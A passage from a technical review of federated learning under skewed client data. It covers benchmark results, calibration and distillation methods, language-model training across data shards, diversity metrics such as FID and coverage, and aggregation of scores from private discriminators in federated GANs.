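Once the client with the 0s and 1s has pushed the other eight probabilities close to zero, $p_0+p_1\approx1$ and the sum reduces to $(p_0-\mathbb{1}[y=0])(w_0-w_1)$. Every image then pushes its features one way or the other along the same line, whereas a client with all ten digits would push them in up to nine independent directions. So once a client has stopped predicting most classes, its gradients also stop training the rest of the network to separate them.

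Averaging doesn't repair this if clients' features collapse along different axes. Ye, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *FedCC*, plotted the features of CIFAR-10 models when each client held one class. Each client's features had collapsed along its own axes, so the feature spaces didn't match, and the averaged model separated the classes poorly.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Aiersilan (2026), in *Benchmarking Federated Learning & Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification*, tested something close to the worst case, in which five clients held almost entirely different categories of 3D shapes. The shapes came from ModelNet40, which has 40 categories and represents each shape by 1,024 points. Aiersilan sorted the 9,843 training shapes by category and split them into five equal slices, one per client. Each client made five passes through its data per round for 20 rounds. Pooled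 training reached 92.3% accuracy, FedAvg reached 58.5%, and FedNova, the best of thirteen federated methods, reached 76.3%.

FedProx reached 71.0% and SCAFFOLD 64.3%, both better than FedAvg. MOON, which pulls each client's features towards the shared model's, reached only 45.8%. Each figure averages three random seeds and uses the best round from each run, which slightly inflates the federated scores. On the other hand, the pooled model trained for 200 passes and the federated ones for 100.

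The four methods that failed outright all change how the server uses the average. The server takes the difference between the old shared model and the average of the returned ones, treats it as a gradient and gives it to an optimiser. FedAvgM adds momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward. FedAdam, FedYogi and FedAdagrad are adaptive, meaning they scale each parameter's step according to the size of its past gradients. All four scored between 4.1% and 6.3%, where random guessing gives 2.5%. FedAvgM and FedYogi labelled 100 of the 2,468 test shapes correctly (4.05%) with every seed, as one would expect from a model that gives every shape the same label.

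Aiersilan suspects that the adaptive optimisers' running estimates of gradient size become unreliable when clients' updates conflict. This can't be the whole explanation, since FedAvgM keeps no such estimates and failed just as badly.

The same thirteen methods ranked differently on a second dataset of 400 head shapes generated by a statistical model of patients with prematurely fused skull bones. Pooled training solved the task completely. FedProx was now the best federated method at 75.8%, while FedNova fell to 50.8% and SCAFFOLD to 36.7%. With 64 training shapes per client, these scores varied a lot between seeds, FedProx's by more than 10 points.

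Losses are much smaller when clients share most classes. In *Med-MMFL*, Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on five medical tasks that combine several kinds of data, such as scans, heart recordings and written reports. The table compares results on their most skewed splits with Aiersilan's results. For the brain scans, the table uses the split by contributing hospital centre. The chest X-ray score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how reliably a model ranks patients with a finding above those without. All scores are out of 100.

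| Task and source | Clients | Pooled | FedAvg | Best federated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes, accuracy (Aiersilan) | 5 | 92.3 | 58.5 | 76.3 (FedNova) |
| Head shapes, accuracy (Aiersilan) | 5 | 100.0 | 69.6 | 75.8 (FedProx) |
| Chest X-ray findings, AUC (Chhetri and colleagues) | 5 | 92.4 | 82.7 | 83.8 (FedProx) |
| Matching X-rays to heart and blood tests, accuracy (Chhetri and colleagues) | 5 | 41.4 | 31.4 | 34.7 (FedProx) |
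| Outlining brain tumours, overlap (Chhetri and colleagues) | 5 | 84.9 | 81.8 | 82.4 (MOON, adapted) |
| Questions about patient records, F1 (Chhetri and colleagues) | 3 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 51.5 (FedProx) |
| Questions about pathology images, F1 (Chhetri and colleagues) | 3 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 87.4 (SCAFFOLD) |

The best method in each row is the one with the highest test score, so someone choosing in advance would usually do worse. SCAFFOLD scored highest on pathology questions but got 17.9 on the matching task, far below FedAvg.

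The ten-point gap between federated and pooled training in the chest X-ray row has little to do with differences between clients. When Chhetri and colleagues gave the five clients similar mixes of findings, FedAvg scored 80.2, lower than with skewed data. The gap may come from the training schedule or the smaller local datasets. Skew did hurt FedAvg on the matching task, where its score with three clients fell from 38.1 on similar data to 33.3 on the most skewed split. That task trains the network to tell each patient's tests from other patients' tests in the same batch, and Chhetri and colleagues suggest that a client with little variety in its data gives the network too few useful contrasts.

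Averaging can lose a lot of accuracy on small datasets, even under mild skew. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) turned tables of numbers into images and split them among five clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 1. FedAvg's accuracy was below that of pooled training by 0.9 points on radar data (Ionosphere), 1.8 on diabetes records, 3.1 on credit records, 4.1 on wine quality and 10.3 on sonar readings. The gaps were larger in macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, so some of the loss was concentrated in particular classes.

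In Lee and colleagues' 2025 study of medical images, the method mattered less than the settings for local training. They divided images of colon tissue and blood cells among 100 clients at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, with ten clients per round. FedAvg scored 93.9% on colon tissue, against 95.0% with identical data, and 92.7% on blood cells, against 96.9%. The best of the five newer methods reached 94.8% and 97.2%, recovering the whole loss on blood cells. But switching the clients' optimiser from plain stochastic gradient descent to RMSProp cut FedAvg's accuracy from over 93% to about 20%. FedDyn, which adds a changing penalty to each client's loss, fell to 45.1% and 29.7% with Adam. Aiersilan used Adam with one learning rate for all thirteen methods, so some of the ranking on 3D shapes may reflect tuning.

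The choice of method mattered again under severe skew. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.001, where nearly every client has one class, FedAvg fell to 54.9% on colon tissue. On blood cells, the best methods still reached about 87%.

### Protecting the last layer

*Logit calibration* changes the local loss so that the model doesn't learn each client's class frequencies. The method in *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*, FedLC, subtracts $\tau n_c^{-1/4}$ from each class's logit before computing the loss, where $n_c$ is the client's number of examples of class $c$ and $\tau$ sets the strength. With $\tau=1$, the subtraction is 0.1 for a class with 10,000 examples and 0.5 for a class with 16, so the network has to learn a higher score for the rare class to compensate. The subtraction grows without limit as $n_c$ approaches zero, which removes a missing class from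 the loss, so local training stops lowering that class's score.

Calibration's measured gain is modest under heavy skew. Ye, Ayan and colleagues tested clients' local models on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and calibration raised accuracy from 17.6% to 19.0% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and from 10.1% to 11.0% at 0.05. When each client holds only one class, calibration leaves it almost nothing to learn, because it has no other class to compare its own with. In that setting on CIFAR-10, Ye, Ayan and colleagues compared their own method with fifteen others, including FedLC, and none of the fifteen exceeded 12.7% accuracy.

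*Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* tested a related correction with a different purpose. Each client multiplies every logit by a number and adds another, without sharing either number. The skin-lesion client with 94.1% of one class can then keep predicting that class often without imposing its class frequencies on the other clients. This makes the model fit each client better, but it does nothing for a patient with a disease the client has never recorded.

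A *fixed classifier head* goes further and leaves the last layer untrained. The server gives each class a weight vector in advance, usually so that the angle between any two vectors is the same and as wide as possible. For ten classes that angle is about 96 degrees. No client can shrink the vector of a class it lacks, and all clients train their features for a given class toward the same direction. This removes only part of the problem, because the loss still pushes features away from the vectors of missing classes.

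*Neural Collapse-Inspired Multi-Label Federated Learning under Label-Distribution Skew* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to images with several labels, such as X-rays that show more than one disease. One feature vector can't point in several directions, so the network extracts a separate vector for each class. Across five datasets and nine settings, the method improved on earlier ones by up to 3.9% in AUC and 4.9% in F1, averaged over classes.

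### Giving clients the classes they lack

The more direct remedy is to give clients some of the data they lack. Zhao and colleagues gave every client the same sample of real images, equal to 5% of the total data, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30 points when each client otherwise held only one class. This requires 5% of the data to be shareable, which hospitals often can't arrange.

In *Federated Learning Empowered by Generative Content*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) instead had each client generate images of every class with a public text-to-image model and add them to its own data. The table compares this method with FedDecorr, which Shi and colleagues proposed to counter dimensional collapse. FedDecorr adds a penalty on the squared correlations between features, which is smallest when the features vary equally in all directions. EuroSAT consists of satellite images, and PACS and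 VLCS mix images from several sources or styles.

| Data and skew | FedAvg | FedDecorr | FedAvg with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, stronger | 61.3 | 64.1 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-10, weaker | 75.9 | 76.2 | 79.7 |
| EuroSAT, stronger | 53.8 | 63.7 | 74.8 |
| EuroSAT, weaker | 75.6 | 69.6 | 84.5 |
| PACS, stronger | 27.2 | 27.5 | 54.4 |
| PACS, weaker | 36.5 | 29.1 | 53.9 |
| VLCS, stronger | 43.7 | 37.0 | 46.5 |
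| VLCS, weaker | 48.0 | 47.7 | 50.5 |

FedDecorr helped in four of the eight settings and hurt in the other four. Its largest gain, ten points, came under strong label skew, the condition most likely to cause collapse. On PACS and VLCS, where images also look different from client to client, it gained almost nothing or lost up to seven points. Adding generated images helped in every setting, by 12 points on average. Once clients had added them, the choice of method hardly mattered on CIFAR-10. On its harder split, all six methods that Ye, Zhu and colleagues tried scored between 73.8% and 74.5%, and FedAvg scored highest. The choice still mattered on PACS under stronger skew, where scores ranged from 48.8% (FedDecorr) to 59.7% (SCAFFOLD).

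He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and reached 91.25% accuracy by training it on all of CIFAR-10. If the two set-ups are comparable, generated images recovered about 13 of the 30 points that FedAvg lost relative to this pooled training on the harder split. The recovered knowledge comes from outside the federation, from a public image generator trained on many pictures of cats and lorries. Ye, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such models represent medical data poorly, so the generated pictures may be useless or misleading for a disease that only one hospital has recorded.

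Clients can also generate the images themselves. Each client trains a small generator on its own data and uploads the generated images, which the server combines into one synthetic dataset for all clients. This dataset can include classes that no public model can generate, but its images are only as good as the clients' generators.

### Distillation

In *distillation*, one model learns to reproduce another's predictions. Federated methods use it to reduce forgetting by adding a term to the client's loss that penalises departures from the shared model's predictions. Aljahdali and colleagues weight this term by class, according to how often the class appears in each model's training data. If all ten digits are equally common in the shared model's training data, the client with only 0s and 1s gets a weight of 1 on each missing digit and about 0.17 on each of its own. The client can therefore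 learn more freely about 0s and 1s while staying close to the shared model's predictions for the other digits.

The server can also use distillation, in which clients send it their predictions on a set of public images and all clients learn from the average. This avoids averaging parameters, so clients can use different networks. *Prediction-space knowledge markets for communication-efficient federated learning on multimedia tasks* (2025) tested such a method on CIFAR-10. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the method scored about 49% and FedAvg about 36%. FedAvg scored higher when the skew was milder, but it sent far more data. The public images were a uniform sample of labelled training data, so part of the gain may come from showing every client all ten classes.

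FedCC, by Ye, Ayan and colleagues, uses unlabelled public images. It adds an "unknown" class to each client's model, which can assign unfamiliar public images to that class. A client that holds only aeroplanes therefore learns to separate aeroplanes from everything else. The server then weights each client's prediction by its model's confidence that the image belongs to one of the client's own classes. With one CIFAR-10 class per client, FedCC reached 67.3% accuracy, while the fifteen other methods did barely better than guessing.

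This shows that ten clients with one class each together hold enough information for a fairly good ten-class classifier. But FedCC combines the outputs of all ten client models, which must each run on every new image, rather than putting that information into one shared model. Its public images are also a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set without the labels, so they include every class in the same style as the rest of CIFAR-10. Under mild skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), FedCC scored 74.7%, below the best averaging method's 76.6%.

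Labels on the public data can make distillation look much better than it is. Aiersilan used a federated model that scored only 8.5% on the 3D shapes to teach a smaller network on the labelled training set. The smaller network scored 92.9%, higher than the pooled model, because it learned from the labels rather than from its teacher. When the distillation losses had no label term, students of the same teacher scored about 17%. On the head shapes, across all thirteen federated methods, the accuracy of students trained without labels followed the teacher's almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), while that of students trained with labels hardly followed it. So a high score after distillation is evidence about the federated model only if the distillation used no labels.

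### Averaging more often

Averaging after every step reproduces pooled training, so clients can also recover accuracy by communicating more often. Aiersilan's clients took about 410 local steps per round. Sending a 5.65-megabyte model to five clients and back transfers 56.5 megabytes per round, or 1.13 gigabytes over 20 rounds. Exchanging gradients after each of the roughly 8,200 steps would transfer about 460 gigabytes, which would take about an hour on a one-gigabit connection. The more frequent exchange should remove most of the 34-point loss, apart from what batch normalisation causes. Five hospitals could reasonably do this for a model this small, but phones could not, nor could hospitals training a large language model.

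### Starting from a pretrained model

Pretraining counters all three mechanisms, because a network that already has good general features changes less during local training. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared random and pretrained starting models on four federated datasets. The pretrained models became more accurate in fewer rounds, and skew affected them less. *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2022) found that pretraining also narrows the gap between FedAvg and pooled training, especially when clients' data differ.

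The medical benchmark fits this pattern. FedAvg came within a point of pooled training on the two question-answering tasks, both of which use BLIP, an image-and-text network that usually comes pretrained. These tasks also differ from the rest in other ways, so this is only weak support. With a good starting model and moderate skew, plain averaging is often as good as anything more elaborate. But pretraining can't supply a class that is absent from the pretraining data. The last layer is also usually new, so training on clients without the class still lowers its logit.

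### Language models on different shards

Language models seem to tolerate differences between clients better than classifiers do. Most of the evidence comes from *low-communication training*, in which distant data centres train one model and synchronise only occasionally. The standard method, DiLoCo (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), is a variant of FedAvg. Each worker takes hundreds of AdamW steps between synchronisations, and the server applies the workers' average change with momentum. This kind of server step later failed on Aiersilan's 3D shapes.

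Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. Eight workers each trained for 64,000 steps, synchronising every 500. In one version, each worker had a random eighth of the data. In the other, each worker had its own cluster of similar texts, grouped by a clustering algorithm. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The model learned faster with random shards early on, but the final perplexity was nearly the same, at 15.08 with random shards and 15.02 with clustered ones.

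Pooled training with eight times the batch size, which uses the same amount of computation, reached a perplexity of 15.30. Pooled training with eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Plain averaging without momentum did poorly.

Momentum on the server probably worked here and failed on the 3D shapes because the language-model workers had examples of more of their classes. A language model's classes are its tokens, the 32,000 words and word pieces that it can predict. Almost any large cluster of web text contains the common ones, so few logits get only downward pushes. The 3D-shape clients, by contrast, had no examples of most categories. The workers in the main experiments also began from a model trained for 24,000 steps on the whole dataset, but this seems to matter less, since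 starting from random parameters raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

Later work tested DiLoCo at larger scale but mostly on evenly mixed data. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters. With eight workers, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. Averaging apparently causes less interference in larger networks, which is consistent with the theoretical result on network width. These runs did not test whether the same holds when the workers' data differ.

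A harder test is to give each worker a different language. *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 15 million parameters on German, English, Spanish, French and Italian web text, one language per worker. The workers ran at different speeds, and each updated the shared model as soon as it finished. The final loss was 7.91 (a perplexity of about 2,700), against 7.35 (about 1,600) when every worker had the same mixture. Perplexity was therefore about 75% higher with separate languages, but both losses are so high that neither model had learned much, and a better-trained model might behave differently.

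Unequal speed harmed the shared model at least as much as unequal data. The English worker was the fastest and supplied 58.2% of all updates, while the two slowest workers together supplied 12%, so the shared model mostly fit the English data. In a second set of runs, training with one fast worker and four very slow ones reached a loss of 7.64. Waiting for all workers before each update gave a loss of 6.62 on the same five languages but made training much slower.

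HeLoCo, the method that Al Asif and colleagues propose, compares each part of an incoming update with the recent direction of the shared model and shrinks the parts that point the other way. In their experiment, it lowered the loss by 0.24 on French and 0.13 on German compared with an earlier correction that treats the whole update alike, although both languages belonged to slow workers. In principle, the method could instead erase what the model can learn from only one worker, because updates from a worker with unusual data will often conflict with the rest. FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids this conflict by keeping modules trained on separate datasets apart and combining them only when the model runs.

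## How is the diversity of a shared model measured?

Overall accuracy can hide that a finished model has lost a class, just as it can hide forgetting between rounds. In the five-client digit example, a model that recognises eight digits perfectly but never predicts a 6 or a 7 scores 80%, the same as a model that gets each of the ten digits right 80% of the time.

### Accuracy by class and by client

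Per-class and per-client accuracy both distinguish the two models, because accuracy for the client with the 6s and 7s is 0% with one model and 80% with the other. The two measures agree here only because each digit belongs to a single client. If one client's customers write all ten digits in an unusual hand, the model can perform badly for that client while its overall accuracy on every digit stays high. And if a disease is spread thinly over forty hospitals, the model can fail to recognize it while accuracy at each hospital barely changes.

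Overall accuracy is the average of the clients' accuracies, weighted by dataset size, as in *Clust-PSI-PFL* (2025). If a client with 1% of the examples falls from 90% accuracy to zero, this lowers overall accuracy by only 0.9 points. Some researchers therefore report the worst client's accuracy, or its distance from the average, as *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) does. Others report the accuracy of the worst tenth of clients. On FEMNIST, the method in *CRAFT* (2026) improved on FedAvgM by 4.2% for the best tenth of clients and by 16.2% for the worst tenth.

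The spread in accuracy between clients can mislead on its own. *FedPCD* (2026) points out that methods stuck near 10% accuracy on ten classes have a small spread, because accuracy is about equally low for every client. In its CIFAR-10 test with 5% of clients per round, the worst client's accuracy was 41.0% with the proposed method and 0.0% with agnostic federated learning, which trains for the least favourable mixture of clients.

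Worst-client scores are also noisy. In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) split text datasets among ten clients and held back a tenth of each client's data for testing. Under their strongest skew, the smallest client had about twenty training examples, so it had only two or three test examples. In one setting, the worst client's score varied by more than 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the random split.

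Testing on a client's own data has a further weakness. If a client holds only one class, a model that always predicts that class scores perfectly there. A single shared model that did this would fail at the other clients, but many studies give each client its own adapted version, and a version that has learned nothing can then get a perfect score. Naseer and colleagues therefore test each client's version on all clients' classes and compute the F1 score for the client's own classes. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. With ten equally common classes, a model that always predicts the same class identifies every example of that class but is right only a tenth of the time, so its F1 drops from 1 on the client's own data to 0.18.

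This choice can change conclusions. An earlier version of Naseer and colleagues' study used one random split and a per-client score that broke down under extreme skew. It found that a pretrained language model widened the gap between the worst client and the rest. The new version found gains for the worst client, which were larger when the pretrained model already predicted the task's text better. They also changed the number of splits and equalised local computation, and they don't estimate how much each change mattered.

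### Fréchet distance and a two-mode example

A generative model has no accuracy, so researchers compare its samples with real data, usually after a pretrained network has turned every image into a vector of features. The most common score is the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), named after the Inception image network. If the real features have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance matrix $C_r$, and the generated ones $\mu_g$ and $C_g$, it is

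$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

This is a distance between two bell curves with those means and covariances, and lower is better. For single numbers with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, it reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$.

Suppose the real data are numbers from two equally common modes, at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Overall, the data have mean 0 and variance $1+0.01=1.01$, so their standard deviation is about 1.005. A generator that produces only the +1 mode has a Fréchet distance of $1^2+(1.005-0.1)^2\approx1.82$ from the data, which reflects the missing mode. But a generator that produces a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.01 has a distance of exactly 0, although 71% of its samples lie more than three standard deviations from either mode.

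The wide curve gets a perfect score because the formula depends only on means and covariances, as Wu (2026) explains in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*. This matters for real images too, because *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) found that the features behind FID don't follow a bell curve. *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that FID rises when a generator simply drops a mode but can mislead when the fault is more complicated.

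*How good is my GAN?* (2018) notes that a poor FID can result from images that are unrealistic or too much alike, and that the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Precision and recall for generated samples are designed to measure the two faults separately. Recall uses a ball around each generated sample, just large enough to reach its third-nearest generated neighbour. Together the balls approximate the region that the generator can produce, and recall is the share of real points inside it. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the real points. The generator stuck at +1 has a precision of 1, since all its samples are realistic, and a recall of one half.

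Recall doesn't measure how often a generator produces each kind of sample. A generator that makes the mode at −1 in only a tenth of its samples still has enough balls there to get a recall of about 1. Outliers also distort recall, because an isolated sample gets a very large ball. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) proposed *coverage* instead, in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Coverage draws the balls around real points and measures the share that contain at least one generated sample.

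Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested these scores on artificial data with known faults. Recall and coverage both passed when a generator dropped nine of ten modes one at a time, but only coverage passed when the nine modes faded together. When one wide component replaced two modes, as in the example above, all six realism scores they tested passed, including precision, and all six diversity scores failed.

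### Pairwise similarity and the Vendi score

Two other measures use only the generated samples. One, *multi-scale structural similarity* (MS-SSIM), compares the local structure of two images at several resolutions and equals 1 when they are identical, so a higher average over all pairs of generated images means less diversity. This average is hard to interpret without the same average for real images, which was already about 0.9 in the brain-scan study *Federated Training Performs as Well as Centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (Shaji, Kurian and colleagues, 2026). In that study, FID improved while diversity fell.

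Average similarity between samples is a poor way to detect one missing mode among many. Two random samples show the same digit 10% of the time when a model generates ten digits equally often, and 11.1% of the time when it generates only nine. If researchers compute the average separately within each class, the averages for the remaining classes do not reveal that one is missing.

The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, estimates how many distinct kinds of sample there are. Put the similarity of every pair of $n$ samples into a matrix, divide it by $n$, and let $\lambda_i$ be its eigenvalues. The score is

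$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

Ten equally common groups that share no similarity give a score of 10, and losing one group lowers it to 9. Real samples rarely fall into such clean groups, and the score depends heavily on the similarity measure.

The table gives all the measures for the two-mode example, computed from 10,000 real and 10,000 generated numbers. Precision and recall use three neighbours and coverage uses five. The similarity of $x$ and $y$ is $e^{-2(x-y)^2}$, which is close to 1 when they are in the same mode and close to 0 when they are in different modes.

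| Generator | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Mean similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| One wide bell curve | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 5.6 |
| Only the mode at +1 | 1.82 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| Both modes, −1 in a tenth of samples | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 1.6 |

The wide curve has more than twice the Vendi score of the real data because it produces numbers that never occur in that data. Both similarity measures give higher scores for this false variety because neither compares the output with real data. Coverage is low for all three faulty generators, but it is nearly the same for the wide curve and the missing mode. Only precision and recall together distinguish all three faults.

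Rare modes barely affect any of these scores. If the mode at −1 held 1% of the real data, a generator without it would have a Fréchet distance of 0.015 and a recall of 0.99. Checking whether a model covers a rare disease requires computing recall for that disease alone, which takes labels and enough real cases. Räisä and colleagues found that the size of the real dataset affects every score they tested, and that many are still affected at around 10,000 examples. They advise against using any of these scores to judge whether a model is good in absolute terms.

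### Scoring a model when nobody holds all the data

Researchers who split a public dataset among simulated clients can keep one test set that includes every class. Hospitals can't pool their test data this way, because it is as private as their training data. This matters little for a shared classifier, because each client can count its correct and incorrect predictions by class, and the server can add up the counts to get the same accuracy and F1 as on the pooled test set.

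Averaging FID across clients doesn't work. If one client holds the −1 mode and another holds the +1 mode, and each computes the Fréchet distance to its own data, a perfect generator gets 1.82 from both, because half its samples come from the other client's mode. A generator that produces only numbers near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gets a better score of 1 from both, though its samples resemble neither client's data. On the pooled data, the perfect generator scores 0 and the other scores 0.82.

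*Consistent Distributed Ranking of Generative Models via Kernel Distances* (Wang, Farnia and colleagues, 2023) proves that no way of combining the clients' FID scores can always recover the ranking from the pooled data. It gives an example with two face generators and six clients whose images differed a lot from one another. The clients' scores averaged 195.04 for one generator and 195.37 for the other, while the pooled scores were 100.49 and 190.93.

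Recall does average correctly across clients. The region a generator can produce doesn't depend on the real data, so each client can report the share of its own records inside that region, and the size-weighted average is the pooled recall. Precision can't be averaged this way, because a sample that looks unrealistic to one client may be typical of another. The separate recall figures also show whose data the generator misses. With the generator stuck at +1, one client reports a recall of 1 and the other 0.

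Wang and colleagues showed that the *kernel distance* also survives averaging, at least for ranking. This score compares the average similarity between real and generated samples with the similarity within each group. If $P_k$ is client $k$'s distribution and $P$ the pooled one, then

$$\mathrm{KD}_{\text{average}}=\mathrm{KD}_{\text{pooled}}+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\mathrm{KD}(P,P_k).$$

The last term is the same for every generator, so the ranking of generators never changes. But the pooled ranking can be poor. With one CIFAR-10 class per client, Wang and colleagues compared a diffusion model with a "generator" that returned only the real photographs of aeroplanes. The aeroplane photographs scored slightly better on pooled kernel distance with a polynomial kernel (0.045 against 0.047), although nine of the ten classes were missing. The diffusion model scored better on pooled FID (63.99 against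 72.13).

### Shared summary statistics

Clients can get the exact pooled FID by sharing sums instead of scores. If all of them use the same feature network, client $k$ sends its number of records $N_k$, the sum of its feature vectors $S_k=\sum h$, and the matrix $G_k=\sum hh^\top$. With $N=\sum_k N_k$, the server computes

$$\mu=\frac1N\sum_kS_k,\qquad C=\frac1N\sum_kG_k-\mu\mu^\top.$$

In the two-mode example with 5,000 numbers each, the clients send sums of −5,000 and +5,000 and sums of squares of 5,050 each. The server computes a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01, the same values it would get from the pooled data. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) and *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning* (2025) use the same sums for other purposes. For Inception's 2,048 features, $G_k$ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, which are easy to send but hard to estimate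 from a few hundred scans. Even with exact pooling, the wide bell curve still scores 0 because FID compares only means and covariances.

In *Covariances for Free* (2024), each client sends the server only the mean and the number of records for each class. The variance of a mean of $n$ records is $n$ times smaller than that of a single record, so the server can estimate a class's covariance by scaling up the variation between the clients' means. This works better with many clients, and if there are few, each can send several means from random subsets of its records. If the clients are hospitals with different scanners, their means also differ for that reason, and the estimate comes out too large.

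Papers disagree about how much private information these statistics reveal. *Geometric Knowledge-Guided Localized Global Distribution Alignment for Federated Learning* (2025) argues that the risk is low, partly because covariance matrices usually have low rank (the data vary in far fewer directions than there are features), which it says should prevent reconstruction. *Differentially Private and Federated Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks* (2025) warns that covariances can let an attacker infer attributes or reconstruct records. The low-rank argument is weak for small clients. A hospital with one patient in a class sends that patient's feature vector as the class "sum", and a matrix $G_k$ built from one record has rank one and determines the vector up to its sign. The counts also reveal how many patients have each diagnosis.

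The risk is much greater if whoever receives the results can choose what clients compute. *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* (Huth, Arruda and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a column of 250 body-mass values in DataSHIELD, a platform for analysing medical data that stay at their institutions. The attackers sent the data's host 250 random vectors, each with one number per patient, and asked for each vector's covariance with the hidden column. Every answer is a linear equation in the 250 unknown values, and solving the equations recovered all of them with errors of at most $2\times10^{-12}$. Adding random noise to the answers didn't prevent this, because repeating the attack averaged the noise out. The attack doesn't work if clients release a fixed set of sums once.

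Clients can also add noise calibrated to *differential privacy*, which guarantees that any one record changes the distribution of the output only slightly. *DP-LDMs* (2023) computes FID this way, from noised means and second moments. When feature vectors are scaled to length at most 1, replacing one record moves the mean of $n$ records by at most $2/n$, and the noise must be proportional to that bound. If each hospital adds its own noise, a hospital with 50 scans needs 200 times as much on its mean as one with 10,000.

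## Does one generative model trained across clients reproduce every client's data?

A missing class is harder to notice in a generator than in a classifier, which gives wrong answers on examples of that class, because the generator never produces the class and its other images can still look fine. The five-client digit split makes the loss easy to see, since no client has images of more than two digits but the shared generator should draw all ten. Whether it does depends on what the clients send and how the server combines it. Researchers have tried this with generative adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and diffusion models.

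### One generator, many private discriminators

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. In one common federated version, the server keeps the generator and each client keeps its own discriminator. The server sends every client a batch of generated images. Each client trains its discriminator on those images and its own real ones, then returns each generated image's score and the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. The server uses the gradients to update the generator so that its images score higher.

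Clients with different data return conflicting scores. A perfect 7 gets a high score from the client with the 6s and 7s and a score near zero from each of the other four, whose discriminators have never trained on a real 7. The server has to combine these five scores into one. *A Distributed Generative AI Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Domain Environments* (Tawfilis, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes MD-GAN as the first distributed GAN. MD-GAN gives all the discriminators equal influence and occasionally swaps them between clients.

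Averaging the scores is the obvious choice, but it gives the wrong answer. Let $p(x)$ be the density of real images at $x$ and $q(x)$ the density of generated ones. A discriminator trained on equal numbers of both does best with the score

$$D(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

the share of images at $x$ that are real. When the generator matches the data, $q=p$ and the score is 0.5 everywhere. Client $j$, with density $p_j$ and a share $\pi_j=n_j/n$ of the data, learns $D_j=p_j/(p_j+q)$ instead. The generator should match the pooled density $p=\sum_j\pi_jp_j$.

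Suppose two clients of equal size have densities of 0.8 and 0 at some image, and the generator's density there is 0.4. The pooled density is also 0.4, so the generator already makes the right number of such images, and the correct score is 0.5. The clients' scores are $0.8/1.2=0.667$ and 0. Their average is 0.333, which pushes the generator to make fewer of these images.

Zhang and colleagues average the *odds* instead, in a method they call universal aggregation. The odds of a score are $D/(1-D)$, and for an ideal discriminator they equal $p_j/q$. The generator's density is now the denominator for every client, so the fractions add up properly:

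$$\sum_j\pi_j\frac{D_j}{1-D_j}=\frac{\sum_j\pi_jp_j}{q}=\frac{p}{q}.$$

In the example the odds are 2 and 0, their average is 1, and odds of 1 correspond to a score of 0.5.

Averaging the clients' scores gives the correct value where their densities agree and too low a value where they differ, because the curve $p/(p+q)$ flattens as $p$ grows. Images that only one client has are therefore scored too low.

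Zhang and colleagues tested almost exactly this case with ten clients. Each client had clothing images from Fashion-MNIST and handwritten images of one digit that no other client had. Suppose clothing makes up half of each client's data and the generator produces only clothing. That clothing then scores $1/(1+2)=0.33$ at every client. A digit can score at most 1 at its own client and 0 at the other nine, so its average is at most 0.1. Because clothing scores higher, training doesn't push the generator toward digits, however long it runs. This calculation ignores the class labels that their generator also received. In the experiment, the generator trained on averaged scores learned only the clothing, while the one trained on averaged odds produced both clothing and digits.

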